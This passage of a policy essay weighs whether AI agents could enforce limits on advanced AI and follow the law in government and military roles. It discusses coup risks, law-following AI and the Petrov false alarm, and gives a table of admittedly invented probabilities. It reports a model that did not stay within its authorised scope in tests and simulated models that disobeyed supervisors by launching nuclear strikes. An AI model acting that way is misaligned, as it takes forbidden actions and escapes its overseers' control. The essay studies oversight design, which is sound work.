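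Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that their scenarios require AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025. They also expect public pressure to make military AI follow the law. But some of the technical obstacles may disappear before the legal safeguards are ready, and a frightened government may not wait for the safeguards.

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, make a similar argument about the American presidency. AI agents would lack a human official's reasons to refuse an illegal order, such as conscience or fear of prosecution under a later president, unless someone built in a substitute. They could also act too quickly for a court to stop them.

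AI agents also would not leak to the press unless someone designed them to report abuses. Much of what the public knows about the Megaspeed case comes from insiders who talked to reporters. If BIS had used AI investigators, they might have followed the instruction to clear every question about Nvidia with their chief, and nobody outside the bureau would have heard about it.

### Law-following AI

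Some researchers argue that governments should use law-following AI, which would carry out instructions only if they were lawful. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* supports the idea but notes that its advocates still have to decide which laws the AI should follow, how it should judge whether an action would break them, and which uses of AI the requirement should cover. A system guarding a data centre in Illinois might face a state law, a federal order and a treaty that all conflict.

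It also matters who interprets the law. If the system accepts the reading of the president's lawyers, he can ask them for a favourable opinion before he gives the order. If it relies on its own reading, the company that trained it has in effect chosen a judge. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could obey court orders automatically. That would help once a court had ruled, but not with an urgent order that raises a question no court has considered.

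A law-following system would also refuse some lawful orders by mistake. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 orders are unlawful, and the system refuses 90 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the lawful ones. It would refuse 9 unlawful orders and about 20 lawful ones, so roughly two in three refusals would be mistakes. Commanders would soon ask for a way to overrule it, and someone planning a coup could use the same override. If the system refused only manifestly unlawful orders, which is the legal standard for soldiers, it would refuse fewer lawful orders, but it would also obey any unlawful order that lawyers could make look arguable.

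An enemy could also exploit legal limits built into weapons, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask how a military could be confident that this would not happen. An enemy who knew that a drone would never fire near a school could park missile launchers beside one. Human soldiers face the same problem, but an enemy who stole a copy of the drone's software could test it in thousands of situations, which is impossible with a soldier.

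Several other safeguards do not require a machine to interpret the law. Davidson and his co-authors suggest that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought's policy paper also suggests requiring several people to authorise its use, and having the systems log their actions and automatically report suspicious behaviour to an oversight body. A president could weaken many of these measures, but would have to persuade or replace more people to do so.

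### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, its computers indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov controlled no missiles, but his job was to assess the warning and report it to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide what to do.

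He told them it was a false alarm, although he later said he had thought the chances were about even. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of missile engines.

A machine could apply part of Petrov's reasoning, although people often cite him as proof that a human should have the last word. Petrov was supposed to use his discretion, so he was not refusing an order. A machine that passed on every high-confidence warning would have passed on the one he received, but a machine programmed to wait for radar confirmation would have held it back that night and on every similar night. Another officer might have passed it on. Petrov said that he was the only one on his team with a civilian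 education and that his colleagues might have reported an attack.

One success is very weak evidence of how reliable people are. Even an officer who judged only one in 20 such warnings correctly could get the first one right. Officers have also judged other warnings correctly. In November 1979, for example, a training exercise got into an American warning computer, and officers realised that the attack it showed was not real. But all these alarms were false, so an officer who dismissed every warning would have a perfect record so far and would fail the first time an attack was real. Petrov's decision shows that a person can catch a machine's error when he has the time and authority to doubt it, but enforcing a restriction on AI also requires people to act when the alarm is true.

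### Restricting AI with AI

If governments restrict advanced AI because nobody can reliably control it, they have a reason not to make it the enforcer. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. An enforcer has to stay within its authority. An AI inspector with permission to search one company's servers, for example, must not break into another company's to look for evidence.

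Fujimoto and Benz describe earlier experiments in which language models played military or political decision-makers in simulated crises. Some disobeyed their supervisor by launching nuclear strikes. Those models are old and the crises were fictional, so the Astra tests are better evidence about current systems. They are also somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI found the problem and withheld the model. But the tests could not have revealed a fault that appears only outside testing.

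The objection has much less force against simple machines. A device that times a signal or counts a chip's operations does not need advanced AI, and no argument can change its reading. The objection applies most to agents that must understand complicated research or outwit a more capable system. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, an enforcement agency would have to use small models, models from before the ban, or a special exemption. An exemption would give the agency the technology that everyone else had given up, and whoever controlled the agency would control that technology too.

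### One lawful order and one unlawful order

A president might give two orders to a unit that enforces limits on AI. The first is to close a laboratory that is illegally training a dangerous model. The second is to seize the laboratory of a company that supports his opponent, and he falsely claims that this company has broken the limit too. Both orders carry his signature and cite the same law. A good arrangement makes the unit very likely to carry out the first order and very unlikely to carry out the second.

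The probabilities in this table are invented. They are based on the assumptions that a judge would approve 95 per cent of lawful orders and 10 per cent of unlawful ones, and that the unit never acts without the judge's approval where the arrangement requires it.

| Arrangement | Closes the dangerous laboratory | Seizes the rival's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that obey the president | 99% | 99% |
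| People who sometimes refuse | 85% | 50% |
| Machines that also need a judge's approval | 94% | 10% |
| People who also need a judge's approval | 81% | 5% |

Making the unit more obedient raises both numbers. Requiring a judge's approval widens the gap between them much more, because the judge can ask for evidence the unit lacks, such as a tamper-resistant record of the laboratory's computing. The judge would have to send the approval directly to the unit so the president's office could not forge it. Someone would also have to be on call at night, in case the dangerous training run was a few hours from finishing.

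The machines look best in this table only if nobody can change their software. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the president can get the requirement for a judge's approval removed. The chance that the machines seize the rival's laboratory then rises from 10 to about 28 per cent. For the human unit it rises less, from 5 to 14 per cent, because some of its members would still refuse. Law-following machines might also refuse, unless the president could also change the part of their software that makes them follow the law.

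The government could also limit what the unit can do. To close a laboratory, the unit needs only to cut off the electricity or let the chips' permits expire. To seize one, it has to enter the building, hold it and take the computers. Machines that can switch chips off but have no weapons and no access to the company's models could therefore close a laboratory but not seize it. The president could still misuse them to switch off the chips of his opponent's supporters, but a court could order those chips switched back on the next day, whereas it could not undo the theft of a model that had already been copied.

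A dangerous laboratory might have its own generators and old chips without locks. Someone would then have to go in to stop the training run, and the government could leave that job to human officers who needed a judge's approval. The officers might spend several hours arguing over the warrant while the run continued.
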